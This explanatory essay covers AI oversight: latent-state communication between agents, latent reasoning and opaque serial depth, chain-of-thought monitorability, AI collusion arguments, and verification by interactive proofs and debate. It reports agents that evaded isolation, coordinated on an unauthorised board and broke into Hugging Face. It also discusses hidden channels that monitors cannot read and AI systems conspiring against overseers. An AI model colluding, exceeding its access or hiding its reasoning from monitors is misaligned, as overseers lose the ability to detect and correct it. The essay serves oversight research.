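Du, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested a method called Interlat in *Enabling Agents to Communicate Entirely in Latent Space*. One model plans a household task in a text-based game, and a second model carries it out. The planner sends the hidden states behind its plan, and the second model learns to interpret them through a small added network.

A receiver with 7 billion weights completed 70.5% of tasks of a familiar kind when it received latent messages, 64.3% when the planner's text replaced them, and 62.1% without any message. On unfamiliar tasks, it completed 65.4%, 62.4% and 62.2%. The advantage was smaller against a separate model that Du and colleagues had trained on full written plans, which completed 67.1% of familiar tasks and 64.9% of unfamiliar ones. On a set of mathematics problems, the model trained on written reasoning scored higher overall,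 at 38.4% to Interlat's 36.9%, but Interlat did slightly better on the hardest problems.

Du and colleagues also trained the planner to compress its messages. Eight latent states were enough to keep performance competitive, so the receiver did not need most of the original message, and communication became up to 24 times faster. They call their work a feasibility study, and they left out tools and repeated exchanges to isolate the effect of the channel.

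A message might improve the receiver's results simply by giving it more computation to work with, even if the receiver doesn't use the content. To test this, Zhang and Emu (2026), in *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, compared three conditions: the right message, a message about a different problem from the same test, and no message. They audited LatentMAS, a system in which models pass on their caches, using Qwen3 models with 4 billion and 8 billion weights. Comparing the wrong message with no message isolates the effect of having some message, and comparing the right message with the wrong one isolates the effect of having the right content. These two effects add up to the total effect, shown here in percentage points of accuracy.

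| Test | Model size | Total effect | Some message, wrong problem | Right content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 4 billion | −1.0 | −6.2 | +5.2 |
| School mathematics | 8 billion | +1.7 | +4.0 | −2.3 |
| Competition mathematics | 4 billion | +15.0 | +8.3 | +6.7 |
| Competition mathematics | 8 billion | +10.0 | +8.1 | +1.9 |
| Science questions | 4 billion | −0.6 | −3.0 | +2.3 |
| Science questions | 8 billion | 0.0 | −1.6 | +1.6 |

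On competition mathematics, more than half of the improvement remained when the message was about a different problem. On school mathematics, the total effect was close to zero because two opposing effects nearly cancelled out, and both reversed in the larger model. Each test used only 40 to 100 problems, so several of the smaller differences could be due to chance. The content of the messages does seem to have helped the 4-billion-weight model on the two mathematics tests.

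*When Does Latent Communication Pay?* (Cheng, Das and Ramnath, 2026) reports a larger audit that explains much of this. The researchers gave the sender four invented facts, each linking one random string of letters to another, and asked the receiver a multiple-choice question about them, on which guessing would score 25%. With the cache built from those facts, a receiver with 8 billion weights answered all 500 questions correctly in each of three runs. With a cache built from irrelevant facts, it scored 23% to 25%. When the cache came from another question's facts, the receiver chose the answer those facts implied about 64% of the time, so it was clearly using the cache's content.

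On standard tests, where the receiver could often work out the answer alone, it scored the same or nearly the same with another question's cache as with the right one. In most of these comparisons, Cheng and colleagues could rule out a difference as large as 2.8 points, the average gain that LatentMAS's developers had claimed for their method. On medical questions, replacing the cache with zeros lowered the score by 14.7 points, but replacing it with another question's cache lowered it by only 0.4. The receiver apparently needed a properly formed cache, whichever question it came from.

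This is not reassuring about control, because an overseer has most reason to worry when one agent knows something that another doesn't, and LatentMAS worked almost perfectly in that situation. Two other systems that Cheng and colleagues audited did worse on the same kind of test. One passed on part of the information, and the other passed on none that they could detect. Ordinary text would also have been enough, since the receiver again answered every question when the researchers put the facts in its prompt. However, they do not treat this as a fair comparison of the two channels.

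*Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents* (Gazzaev, Muravyov and colleagues, 2026) found that the content of messages mattered on natural questions too. Diffusion language models write by repeatedly revising a whole passage, and the experimenters let two of them exchange latent messages between revisions. Each agent was given one of the two facts needed to answer a science question. Accuracy was 72.6% without messages. It rose to 80.8% with the right messages and fell to 46.8% with messages from a different question.

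In another of their tests, one agent held a table of codes in ten slots, and the other knew which slot's code it needed. The agents succeeded every time with latent messages and about 10% of the time without them. Each message could carry 8,192 bits, but identifying one of ten slots takes only about 3.3 bits. The channels also needed separate training for each task, and a channel trained for one task showed no detectable benefit on others.

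When Gazzaev and colleagues changed an entry in the table, the receiving agent gave the substituted code every time. This suggests that an overseer could use such substitutions to test whether a message nobody can read carries a particular fact, without translating the rest of it. But she could miss any fact she didn't think to test for.

### Where developers might use latent channels

No public evidence shows that agents in any deployed frontier system exchange latent states instead of text. Researchers need access to the internals of both models, so the audits and Interlat used openly available ones, with at most 14 billion weights. Developers do reuse caches to avoid processing the same text twice, but Liu treats this as separate from sending messages between agents. Developers don't publish everything about how their systems work, so agents in some systems could be exchanging latent states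 without public knowledge.

Companies have good reason to keep using text when their agents communicate with other companies' agents, because text works between any two models and leaves a record that both sides can check. A company that runs thousands of copies of its own model has less reason to use text between them. The copies need no translation, the company controls both ends of the channel, and faster communication saves it money. If latent communication spreads, it will therefore probably start inside large AI companies, where outsiders are least likely to notice it.

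Xie and Alanwar, who cite the audit by Zhang and Emu, think people should judge any new language for agents by whether a person can audit it. They describe a 2025 demonstration in which two voice agents switched from English to modem-like sounds after discovering that both were AI systems. The sounds encoded ordinary text that anyone with the right software could recover, so the switch was less of a loss of oversight than it looked. This kind of decoding would not work on a cache, which contains no hidden sentence.

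Liu suggests pairing a short readable statement with a latent message and binding the two cryptographically so that nobody can alter either in transit. This would protect against tampering, which a check of the text alone can miss. It would not show that the statement accurately described the latent message, because a deceptive sender could sign a misleading statement along with the message.

### Being able to conspire, and wanting to

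AI agents that can communicate might check one another's work, and many people hope to control AI systems by having other AI systems monitor them. That plan fails if the monitors side with the systems they monitor.

Yudkowsky argues in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that sufficiently intelligent AI systems would probably cooperate with each other rather than serve people. In his main example, one AI designs a technology and another, with entirely different goals, checks the design for people. The designer can commit to sharing the future with any checker that lets the design through. If the checker is intelligent enough to verify that commitment, both do better by cooperating than by serving people. Humans can't join such a bargain because they can't reliably analyse a superintelligence's code, so they can't verify its promises or make equally credible ones. Yudkowsky concludes that the systems would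 in effect act as one agent.

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Bárász, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) shows that simple programs that can read each other's source code can cooperate in a game where each would normally gain by betraying the other. They cooperate because each proves that the other will. Nobody knows how to prove anything comparable about neural networks with a trillion weights. Yudkowsky assumes that superintelligences would find a way to prove it, or would at least predict one another well enough to cooperate.

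Drexler, whose idea of confining powerful machines Vinge had criticized, argues in *Applying Superintelligence Without Collusion* (2022) that collusion among many capable systems is fragile. A conspiracy to deceive people would fail if any system able to reveal it did so. He adds that people can make collusion more fragile by using systems with different training and roles, restricting their contact and memory, and rewarding some of them for exposing faults in the others' work.

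Suppose 100 systems could each reveal a plot, and each has a 5% chance of doing so. If they decide independently, the chance that all of them stay silent is

0.95<sup>100</sup> ≈ 0.6%.

If the AI systems are identical copies in the same situation, they may all make the same decision, and the chance that all of them stay silent could be as high as 95%. The sameness that lets Hinton's copies pool their learning also weakens Drexler's safeguard. Copies may not need to communicate to coordinate, since each can predict the others' actions by considering what it would do itself. Using models from several developers would help, unless they had all learned the same habits from similar data.

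Yudkowsky and Drexler also differ over what AI systems will want. Yudkowsky expects highly capable systems to have far-reaching goals, while Drexler thinks people can get much of what they need from systems with bounded tasks. A system can be bribed with a share of the future only if it has plans for the future, so one that does a single task, keeps no memory of it and has no preference about what happens next would have nothing to gain. Drexler's safeguard also requires people to recognise true accusations. Some theoretical methods for checking a stronger system also depend on the assumption that several such systems can't talk to each other.

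Better communication channels make the most difference when AI systems have a reason to evade control but aren't yet capable enough to coordinate without communicating. Channels matter less if superintelligences can coordinate just by predicting one another, because cutting every connection between them won't prevent coordination. They also matter less if systems aren't inclined to work against people, because fast private channels will then mostly help them do their jobs.

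### The message board in the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI agents with a shared reason to evade their limits broke into Hugging Face, coordinating through messages even though they were supposed to be isolated from one another. In August, METR, an organisation that tests AI models, published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, which found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

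The messages seem to have been at least partly in ordinary language. The Bengali-language newspaper Ajker Patrika reports that Hinton told The Guardian about agents that learned to communicate when people thought they couldn't, and that used expressions such as "Oh my God". He said they did not really mean it and were only imitating human words. METR could also study the agents' reasoning afterwards and judge what they had been trying to do.

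Nobody who could have stopped the agents appears to have been reading the board during the attack. According to OpenAI's technical report and Fortune's coverage at the time, the attack ran from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI did not find that its own agents were probably responsible until 20 July, and it then moved to contain them.

A team of 50 could have read all 70,000 items in about ten hours if the items averaged 100 words, but that average is a guess, and files can be much longer. An overseer would not have needed to read them all, because the agents were supposed to be isolated and a single message between them, whatever it said, was enough to show that something had gone wrong. An automatic counter on the connection could have raised the alarm, but only if somebody had known that the connection existed.

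OpenAI's agents used a channel that people could read, and they escaped notice because nobody was watching it. The incident is therefore poor evidence that control fails because machines communicate too fast or in ways people can't understand. It is better evidence against relying on isolation, one of the safeguards Drexler recommends. Roughly 500 agents did not join the attack, but neither they nor any reports they may have made stopped it. However, the agents came from one developer and were taking part in one evaluation, so they lacked the diversity and opposed incentives that Drexler also considers important.

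The agents' aims were narrower than those in Yudkowsky's example. METR concluded that they seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the evaluation's scoring worked. That shared interest was apparently enough for them to cooperate in breaking into a company, without any hostility towards people. Ajker Patrika reports that some people saw the incident as a warning of worse to come, while others said the systems were only following instructions and critics were treating them as human. But following instructions doesn't explain the unauthorised board.

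If the agents had exchanged latent states instead, a monitor could still have detected the traffic, traced it and cut the connection, but investigators would have had much more trouble finding out what the 700 agents were trying to do.

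## Readable reasoning, and what would replace it

METR could study what the Hugging Face agents had been trying to do because the agents left readable reasoning. Most of today's capable language models write a chain of thought before answering. The model reads this working text back as it goes, and an overseer can read it too. In some forecasts of lost control, developers replace this text with a richer internal channel, and people lose their best way to see what the models are planning.

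### Why models write their reasoning down

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which consist of a stack of layers. To produce one token, the model sends information up the stack once, from the first layer to the last. Later tokens can use the work done on earlier ones, but only at layers above the one where it was done. A result from layer 60 for one token can affect layer 61 for the next, but not layer 1. The only route from the top of the stack to the bottom is the token itself, which the model picks at the top and then takes in as its next input.

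A model with 100 layers can therefore perform only so many consecutive steps before it has to write something down. It can do many computations in parallel, but if each step needs the result of the one before, it eventually runs out of layers. Suppose a puzzle starts with a number and applies a rule 1,000 times, each time to the previous result. Unless there is a shortcut, the model must write down intermediate results and continue from them. Korbak and colleagues argued in 2025 that this forces long chains of reasoning to pass through the text. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, three researchers at Google DeepMind, later turned the argument into something measurable in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (2026).

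The text is readable because models first learn by imitating human writing, so their tokens start out with the meanings people give them. Later training rewards models for reaching correct answers, so they also learn to use the text for that purpose. Brown-Cohen and colleagues think this later training has so far shaped the text less than imitation has, but that this may change if developers do much more of it.

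The argument has limits. If a decision takes few consecutive steps, a model can make it without any of it appearing in the text, however important it is. When reasoning does pass through the text, the information must be there in some form, but a reader may not understand it, and the reasons a model gives may not be the ones that determined its answer. Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese* concedes that with thousands of AIs, the reading will fall to AI monitors that make mistakes.

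### How much models can do without writing

*Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (Ward, Gould, Woodruff et al.) measures how much reasoning models can do without writing it down. The study tested 14 models, from GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-5.5 (2026), on 43 sets of questions about mathematics, coding, general knowledge, tool use and safety. Prompts and output format limits kept each model from writing any reasoning before its answer.

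The researchers then estimated how long each question takes a person who has a calculator, pencil and paper, and fitted a curve to each model's results. If t is the human time, the curve has the form

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)<sup>β</sup>),

where β sets how steeply success falls as questions get longer. The number h is the model's 50% time horizon, because the chance of success is one half when t equals h. With β = 1, the model would answer a third of the questions that take people twice as long as h.

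GPT-5.5 had a horizon of about three minutes. Since 2019 the horizon has doubled about every 373 days, though the 95% confidence interval is wide, from 167 to 691 days. If the trend continues, models will reach about seven minutes by 2028 and 25 minutes by 2030. A second measure rated each question by the fewest reasoning tokens that another model, o3-mini, needed to solve it. On that scale, GPT-5.5 could solve questions that took o3-mini about 1,500 tokens without writing out its own reasoning, and this figure doubled about every 437 days.

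The researchers had measurements of human times for only some of the questions, so many of the times are estimates by Claude Opus 4.7, another language model. The growth rate changed little when they used only the measured times. Some questions test memory more than reasoning, which would make the horizon look longer than it is. But models trained to reason in writing may do unusually badly when forced to answer at once, so Ward and colleagues treat their result as a lower limit on what a model could do unseen. They did not measure how much models actually keep out of the text.

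Ward and colleagues think three minutes may be enough to decide whether to comply with an instruction, but probably not for complicated long-term planning. Twenty-five minutes would allow much more. The absolute time is what matters to an overseer worried about one particular plan, but the unwritten part has been shrinking relative to everything models can do. An earlier study of software tasks found that the horizon with written reasoning doubled every 182 days. If both trends held, the unwritten horizon would halve relative to the written one about once a year. This comparison is rough because the two studies used different tasks, but Ward and colleagues do attribute most of the progress since GPT-4 to written reasoning.

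### Letting the model keep its thoughts

Writing a token discards most of what the model has just computed, since a latent state can hold thousands of times as many bits. Latent reasoning avoids this loss by sending the state itself back to the model's first layers. Researchers also call this neuralese, and it is important in *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress published in 2025. Astral Codex Ten, whose author helped write the scenario, explains that the scenario presents neuralese as a prelude to AIs that could escape human monitoring. When a model's thoughts are passed along as long lists of numbers, a person reading them can't tell which ones contain a plan to do harm.

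Researchers had already built small versions of the technology the scenario relied on when it came out, though critics complained that the technology was hypothetical. Meta's COCONUT, from 2024, feeds the model's final latent state back in as its next input without producing a token.

Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Full-bandwidth Transformer*, keep the token and send the state along with it. Let h be the latent state at the top of the stack after the last token, and e the list of numbers that represents that token. The next input is

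(W<sub>H</sub>h) ⊙ σ(W<sub>G</sub>e),

where W<sub>H</sub> and W<sub>G</sub> are tables of learned weights, σ squeezes each number to between 0 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. The token works like a row of dials that turn parts of the state up or down. The model still produces ordinary text, and its users would see nothing unusual, but each step now starts from everything the top layer held, in addition to the one word it chose.

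Ordinary transformers train quickly because they process all the tokens of a text at once. With feedback, each token needs the state from the one before, so the tokens would have to be processed one at a time. Wang and colleagues avoid this by running the whole text through the model two or three times and giving each token the state that the token before it reached on the previous run. They do this only in about the last quarter of training, so a developer could train an ordinary model first and add the feedback late.

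They trained models with a billion weights on up to 400 billion tokens. The models matched or came close to standard models trained on about 1.5 times as much text, and needed almost no extra computation to write each token. After further training to follow instructions, the best-trained version beat a standard model trained on a trillion tokens on three of four tests of mathematics and coding. Part of this gain comes from extra computation during training, which took 1.28 to 1.5 times as much because of the repeated runs. The models also tended to write shorter reasoning, as expected if they were carrying intermediate results in the latent state. That effect weakened when they had seen worked examples written by ordinary models.

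A follow-up in November, *Attention Latent Feedback* (Xiong, Chen and colleagues, 2026), let the model keep more by having every layer read what the deeper layers had computed for the previous token. In the largest model tested, with 4 billion weights, average accuracy on seventeen tests rose from 45.1% to 47.0%, with about 1% more computation per token. Feeding back a state from somewhat below the top layer improved predictions more than feeding back the top layer's state, perhaps because the top layer specialises in choosing the next word, which the model receives anyway. If so, the most useful information to keep is what the words don't already convey.

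Xiong and colleagues list about ten related designs, including one from ByteDance. The published results come from models far smaller than the ones leading companies sell, so they don't establish how large the benefit would be in those larger models.

### Counting the steps nobody can read

Opaque serial depth measures how far a design lets a model reason between readable points. To calculate it, Brown-Cohen and colleagues draw the whole computation as a network of simple operations, each taking at most two numbers. They mark the points that people can read, such as the tokens, and look for the longest path that avoids them. More exactly, let f<sub>u</sub> be the function that computes a readable point u from the readable points before it. Then

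opaque serial depth = max<sub>u</sub> Depth(f<sub>u</sub>),

where Depth is the number of consecutive operations in the shallowest network of reasonable size that computes the function. The size limit is there because a gigantic table listing the answer to every possible input would be very shallow.

The worked example is a tiny neural network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output. Each hidden unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results, and replaces a negative total with zero.

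1. In the first hidden layer, each unit has only one input. It takes one step to multiply and one to replace negatives, which makes 2.
2. Each unit in the second layer has four inputs. It multiplies all of them at once (1 step), adds them in pairs and then adds the two sums (2 steps), and replaces negatives (1 step), which makes 4.
3. The output multiplies four numbers (1 step) and adds them (2 steps), which makes 3.

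The total is 2 + 4 + 3 = 9. Suppose the network runs three times, with each output serving as the next input. The longest unreadable path is still 9 if people can read the number that passes between runs, but 27 if they can't, even though the machine does the same computation in both cases.

Nine is an upper bound. This network turns one number into another, so its whole behaviour is one zigzag line on a graph, which the rules would let a single operation compute. Real models take in far too many numbers for that, and nobody has a practical way to find their shallowest equivalent. For Gemma 3, a family of openly available Google models, the upper bounds range from 4,490 steps for the smallest version analysed to 11,662 for the largest.

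Deciding which points are readable is harder than the counting itself. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, November 2026), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, proposes a rule. A point counts as readable if the model first learned to produce human-understandable material there, if its outputs are still drawn from that vocabulary, and if nobody has retrained the model to treat them as some other kind of data. An outsider who has the model's design and training plan can apply this rule before training begins. However, a chain of thought still counts as readable under the rule if later training turns it into gibberish. A low score therefore means that long reasoning has to pass through tokens that began as human language, and a developer must check separately whether people can still follow them.

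Redwood also allows each operation to do more, which brings the smallest Gemma 3 model down from 4,490 steps to 1,954. For a standard transformer, its measure is roughly

L × (4 log<sub>2</sub>d + log<sub>2</sub>S + 17),

where L is the number of layers, d the length of the latent state, S the number of tokens in view, and both logarithms are rounded up. A model with 100 layers, states of 8,192 numbers and about a million tokens in view has a depth of 100 × (52 + 20 + 17) = 8,900. Doubling the length of the states would add only 400 steps, while doubling the layers would add 8,900.

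Other designs with the same stack come out very differently:

| Design | What passes from one step to the next | Longest unreadable path |
|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | A token | 8,900 |
| Looped transformer that runs its stack three times per token | A token | 26,700 |
| 1,000 steps of latent reasoning without text | A latent state | 8.9 million |
| Full-bandwidth transformer writing 1,000 tokens | A token and a latent state | 8.9 million |

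The full-bandwidth model scores as high as the one that writes nothing, because a path through its latent states bypasses every token it writes. Wang and colleagues point out that their design adds no consecutive computation overall, since an ordinary model writing 1,000 tokens also runs its stack 1,000 times. But the ordinary model has to pass its progress through a token after each run.

Depth in openly available models has grown slowly. Sheffield and colleagues found none that reasons in text with a depth above 17,000. Depth has risen roughly with the fourth root of the number of weights a model uses per token. If developers keep increasing training computation fivefold a year and divide it between larger models and more text in the usual way, depth will grow by about 22% a year (5<sup>1/8</sup> ≈ 1.22) and double every three to four years. Switching to full-bandwidth designs would increase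 depth far more than this.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro scores unusually high on this measure because of two small calculations in each of its 61 layers, which together add 12,200 steps. Each calculation handles only 16 numbers and contains nothing the model has learned, so it could hardly conceal a plan. Sheffield and colleagues say that counting these steps is a flaw in their definition.

Depth also doesn't measure improvement in what a model can do within a fixed number of steps. The horizon that Ward and colleagues measured doubled about once a year, much faster than depth grew in open models. Models have evidently learned to do more in each pass, and they would probably keep improving in this way even if every developer kept to text.

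### What changed with Astra

In early September 2026, The Information reported that OpenAI had built its new model, GPT-6 Astra, with a technique called recurrent depth. Fortune (2026) explained that the technique makes models cheaper to run but leaves part of their reasoning outside natural language. In *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, Hashim (2026) reports that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, a co-author of Redwood's paper, said the news, if true, might be the worst single development for AI safety so far.

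Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied within hours. *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* quotes his statement that the depth of OpenAI's frontier models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". If that is right and covers every unreadable path, Astra can't be passing latent states from token to token, because doing so would make it thousands of times deeper. The description fits a looped transformer much better, which repeats some layers before each token and then writes the token as usual.

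A twofold increase in depth could still matter. It would take three to four years at the rate open models have been growing. Sheffield and colleagues also think OpenAI's models just before Astra may have been somewhat shallower than GPT-4, in which case Astra could be two or three times as deep as its predecessors.

OpenAI said it was less able to monitor Astra than the previous model, as Mint's *Caution* reports. It is uncertain whether looping is the cause. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about how language models work, argues that reusing layers doesn't by itself suppress written reasoning, and that a larger ordinary model would also need fewer written steps. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang, 2026) found that more looping made reasoning harder to monitor on some tasks, but that looped models were not systematically harder to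 monitor than comparable ordinary ones.

The change that *AI 2027* describes has happened in small research models, but there is no public evidence that it has happened in a leading commercial model. Astra seems to be a much smaller step in the same direction.

### Can people read the latent states?

Switching away from text would be a much smaller loss if people could translate latent states into words. The most encouraging evidence comes from DiffusionGemma, a Google model that writes by filling a block with random tokens and repeatedly revising the whole block. Between revisions it passes on the current tokens and, for each position, a list of numbers that nobody can read directly. Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026) calculated in *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* that this gives it up to 28.6 times the opaque serial depth of Gemma 4, the ordinary model it derives from.

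The unreadable list the model passes on is a weighted blend of all the tokens in its vocabulary. It is the sum of p<sub>v</sub>e<sub>v</sub>, where p<sub>v</sub> is the probability the model gives to token v and e<sub>v</sub> is the list of numbers that represents v. A blend of 100,000 tokens could hide a lot of information in the less likely ones. The researchers therefore left only the eight most likely tokens at each position unchanged, or only those with a probability above 3%, and evened out the differences among the rest. The model did as well as before on tests of coding, mathematics and science, so it had not been relying on any information in the less likely tokens.

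They then examined the surviving tokens in 800 requests from real users. Those above the 3% threshold were mostly guesses at the final text, matching or resembling the word that ended up in that position or a nearby one. If such guesses count as readable, DiffusionGemma's depth falls to 1.1 times that of Gemma 4. The two models were also about equally easy to monitor.

Most of the transparency survived in this case, but Engels and colleagues warn that it may not in others. DiffusionGemma's design pushes the numbers towards the representations of words. A different design, or heavy training on nothing but correct answers, could move them away. Xiong and colleagues found a preference for middle-layer states, which are less closely tied to the next word, and this may be an early sign of such a shift.

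A reader may also understand each snapshot without being able to follow the reasoning. In ordinary text, a later word can't have influenced an earlier one. But DiffusionGemma can change any word at any revision, and Engels and colleagues found early signs that it sometimes works out a later part of the text before the earlier part meant to lead up to it. It would therefore be a mistake to read the finished text as a record of how the model reached its conclusion.

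Another method works on ordinary latent states. Researchers train a copy of a model to describe the original's states in plain language, and train a second part to rebuild the states from the description. If the rebuilt state is close to the original, the description must have captured most of the information in the original. Sheffield and colleagues argue that strong training for accurate rebuilding rewards any text that allows the states to be rebuilt, whether or not it means what it appears to mean, so a perfect score could come from a code that happens to use English words.

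They expect these methods to become less effective as models grow, and doubt that they can fully replace a readable chain of thought. They would also class DiffusionGemma as a model of high opaque depth, despite the evidence from Engels and colleagues. The two groups' approaches are useful at different stages. A developer deciding what to train next year has no finished model to examine and must judge by the design. Once the model exists, the developer can learn more about it from tests like those on DiffusionGemma than from a count of steps.

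### For and against a switch

The main arguments for latent reasoning are that it could lower costs and make models more capable. A model that has to write out its reasoning takes longer and costs more to run, and it must work out again whatever it can't put into words. Fortune notes that customers already complain about what the strongest models cost to run. Developers who avoid latent reasoning may also fear that rivals will adopt it. Pachocki said he wanted to prevent that kind of race.

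The chain of thought is useful to overseers even though it was never a complete or reliable account of how a model reaches its answers. Engels and colleagues cite several evaluations in which monitors that could see the chain of thought did far better than monitors that couldn't, and METR was also able to use an imperfect record. The argument that people would lose little without the chain of thought, because it is incomplete and unreliable, overlooks this usefulness.

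The main argument against switching is that a model could then carry out long chains of reasoning without writing them down. Sheffield and colleagues expect many of the most dangerous things an AI could do to require this much reasoning, since a serious plan has to be developed, checked and revised. A model of low opaque depth would have to do some of that work in text, whereas a model of high opaque depth might still write its plans down out of habit, but its design wouldn't require it to, and ordinary training could remove the habit. Its thinking might also drift further from human patterns, with several lines of thought running at once, which would make the latent states harder to interpret.

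This argument doesn't cover harm that takes little planning, and it weakens as models learn to do more in a single pass. It is strongest for the next few years, while the tasks models can do without writing out their reasoning are still only minutes long.

The published figures suggest that companies would give up only a modest advantage by waiting. Training computation at the leading companies has grown about fivefold a year, so an advantage equal to 1.5 times as much training is worth about three months of growth. That matters to a company in a close race, but losing the main record of what its models are thinking would matter much more. This comparison could change if the advantage grows with scale, or if further training teaches models to use the latent channel much better than these small ones do. Outsiders don't know whether either is true, though companies that have run such experiments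 would.

### Telling outsiders about the design

Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026), published a week after Fortune's report on Astra, asks AI companies to do three things:

1. Report regularly how far their designs allow latent reasoning or latent communication between models, with an outside body confirming the figures.
2. Share their evidence about how easy their models are to monitor, and let outside experts see the full results and run experiments of their own.
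3. Publish a policy on which designs they regard as risky, what evidence would reassure them, and how they weigh performance against readable reasoning.

The reports would cover every general-purpose model at least as capable as the best public model of six months earlier, including prototypes used only inside the company. Prototypes matter because a company can drop a design more easily before it has built products on it. Redwood Research suggests opaque serial depth as the basic figure, since a company can state one number without publishing its design. The outside body could check a company's claims without seeing the design, by interviewing employees and giving them a way to report false ones.

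The proposal relies on companies' cooperation, and they would still have to reveal some trade secrets. Measuring the longest path would also miss much of what agents exchange by sharing parts of their caches, since they could pass a great deal of unreadable information this way while adding very little to the path. Redwood therefore asks companies to describe separately how their agents communicate.

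Pachocki's statement about Astra is close to the kind of figure the proposal asks for, but no outside body has publicly confirmed it. Redwood recommends giving depth as a multiple of the depth of an openly available model, because anyone can calculate that model's depth. OpenAI has never published GPT-4's design, so outsiders who hear that Astra is less than twice as deep as GPT-4 still don't know how deep that is.

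## Whether a weaker overseer can check a stronger system

Even perfectly readable reasoning helps an overseer only if she can tell whether it is sound. She may be able to tell even when the system is far more capable than she is, though forecasts of lost control usually assume she can't. Checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. Someone who could never solve a hard sudoku can check a finished one in a minute or two. Computer scientists have proved that the difference can be enormous, even when the checker has no reason to trust whoever supplies the answer. Their proofs assume conditions that human overseers only partly meet, including some about who can communicate with whom.

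### Questioning an all-powerful prover

An interactive proof is a conversation between a verifier that has limited computing power and a prover that has unlimited computing power and may lie. The verifier asks questions, some chosen at random, and then accepts or rejects the prover's claim. In a valid protocol, an honest prover can get a true claim accepted, and no prover has more than a small chance of getting a false one accepted.

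A standard example uses graphs, which are sets of points with lines joining some of the pairs. Two graphs count as the same if relabelling the points of one produces the other. A prover can show that two graphs are the same by supplying the relabelling, which the verifier checks line by line. It is harder to show that they differ, because 100 points allow about 10<sup>158</sup> relabellings, and the verifier can't try them all. The following protocol avoids the search:

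1. The verifier secretly tosses a coin to choose one of the two graphs.
2. It shuffles that graph's labels at random and sends the result to the prover.
3. The prover has to name the graph that the verifier started from.
4. They repeat this 20 times, and the verifier accepts only if every answer is right.

If the graphs differ, the prover can always tell which one it received. If they are the same, the shuffled graph contains no clue about the coin, so the prover has to guess. Its chance of guessing right 20 times in a row is 1 in 1,048,576. The verifier does nothing harder than tossing coins and shuffling labels, and it doesn't need to know how the prover recognises the graphs. It needs to keep the coin tosses secret, because a prover that could see them would pass every round.

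The computer scientist Adi Shamir established how far this method reaches by proving that two classes of yes-or-no questions, IP and PSPACE, are the same. IP contains the questions that a fast verifier can settle by questioning a prover it doesn't trust. PSPACE contains those that a computer can settle with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. For example, working out who wins from a given position in a large board game with a turn limit might take longer than the age of the universe, but it needs little memory because the computer can explore one line of play at a time. An all-powerful prover could convince an ordinary laptop of the right answer fairly quickly. A gap in ability, however large, therefore doesn't by itself make checking impossible.

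*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) applies the idea to a person deciding whether to accept one language model's answer. The person accepts the answer only if it passes a series of checks, each with a known limit on how often a false claim can pass. If that limit were 20%, a false claim would pass five checks at most about 0.03% of the time. The limit has to hold however the conversation goes, because the model's replies can steer the person towards checks that a false claim would pass.

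### Two provers who cannot talk

A verifier can check even more if it questions two provers who can't communicate. Suppose both falsely claim that a map with 100 borders can be coloured with three colours so that no neighbouring regions match. In each round, the verifier picks a border at random and asks the first prover for the colours on both sides. It asks the second prover for the colour of one of those two regions, also chosen at random. It rejects the claim if the first prover gives matching colours or if the provers disagree about the region they were both asked about.

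The second prover doesn't know which border the verifier picked, so its answers amount to a fixed colouring of the map, and that colouring must give the same colour to both sides of at least one border. When the verifier picks such a border, the first prover has to name two different colours, which contradicts the second prover's answer for at least one of the regions. The verifier has at least a 1 in 200 chance of catching the lie each round. After 2,000 rounds, the chance that the lie goes undetected is below 1 in 20,000.

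If the provers can talk, the first tells the second which border came up, and they agree on two different colours. They will pass every round, so two provers are no more useful to the verifier than one.

For a map this small, an honest prover could send a full colouring. Isolating the provers helps when a proof is too long to send. In 1990 László Babai, Lance Fortnow and Carsten Lund proved that MIP = NEXP. MIP is the class of questions that a fast verifier can settle with several isolated provers. NEXP is, roughly, the class of questions where a "yes" answer has a proof that a computer could check, even if that proof is exponentially long. A question of 100 symbols might need a proof of 2<sup>100</sup> steps. Computer scientists generally believe that NEXP is larger than PSPACE, though nobody has proved it. If the provers can talk to each other, the verifier can again settle only the questions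 in PSPACE.

This result supports the claim that communication between AI systems weakens oversight, and it also shows by how much. When the provers can talk to each other, the verifier can check only what it could check with one prover. The theorem holds even if the provers agree on a strategy before the questioning starts. Identical copies therefore gain nothing here from predicting each other's decisions, although that ability would help them conspire in other settings. An overseer only has to keep the systems apart while she questions them, but OpenAI failed to do this with the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

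### Debate between AI systems

In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed making two AI systems compete in front of a human judge. Both systems receive a question and state their answers, which may be the same. They then take turns making short statements, and the judge picks as the winner whichever gave the most true and useful information. The proposal depends on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie."

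One of their examples is counting prime numbers. Suppose Alice claims there are seven primes between 1 and 16, when there are only six.

1. Alice has to split her total between the two halves of the range. She claims four primes from 1 to 8 and three from 9 to 16. Bob disputes the second figure.
2. She claims one prime from 9 to 12 and two from 13 to 16. Bob disputes the second figure again.
3. She claims one from 13 to 14 and one from 15 to 16. Bob disputes the last pair.
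4. She has to claim that 15 or 16 is prime, and she chooses 15. The judge sees that 15 is 3 × 5, so Bob wins.

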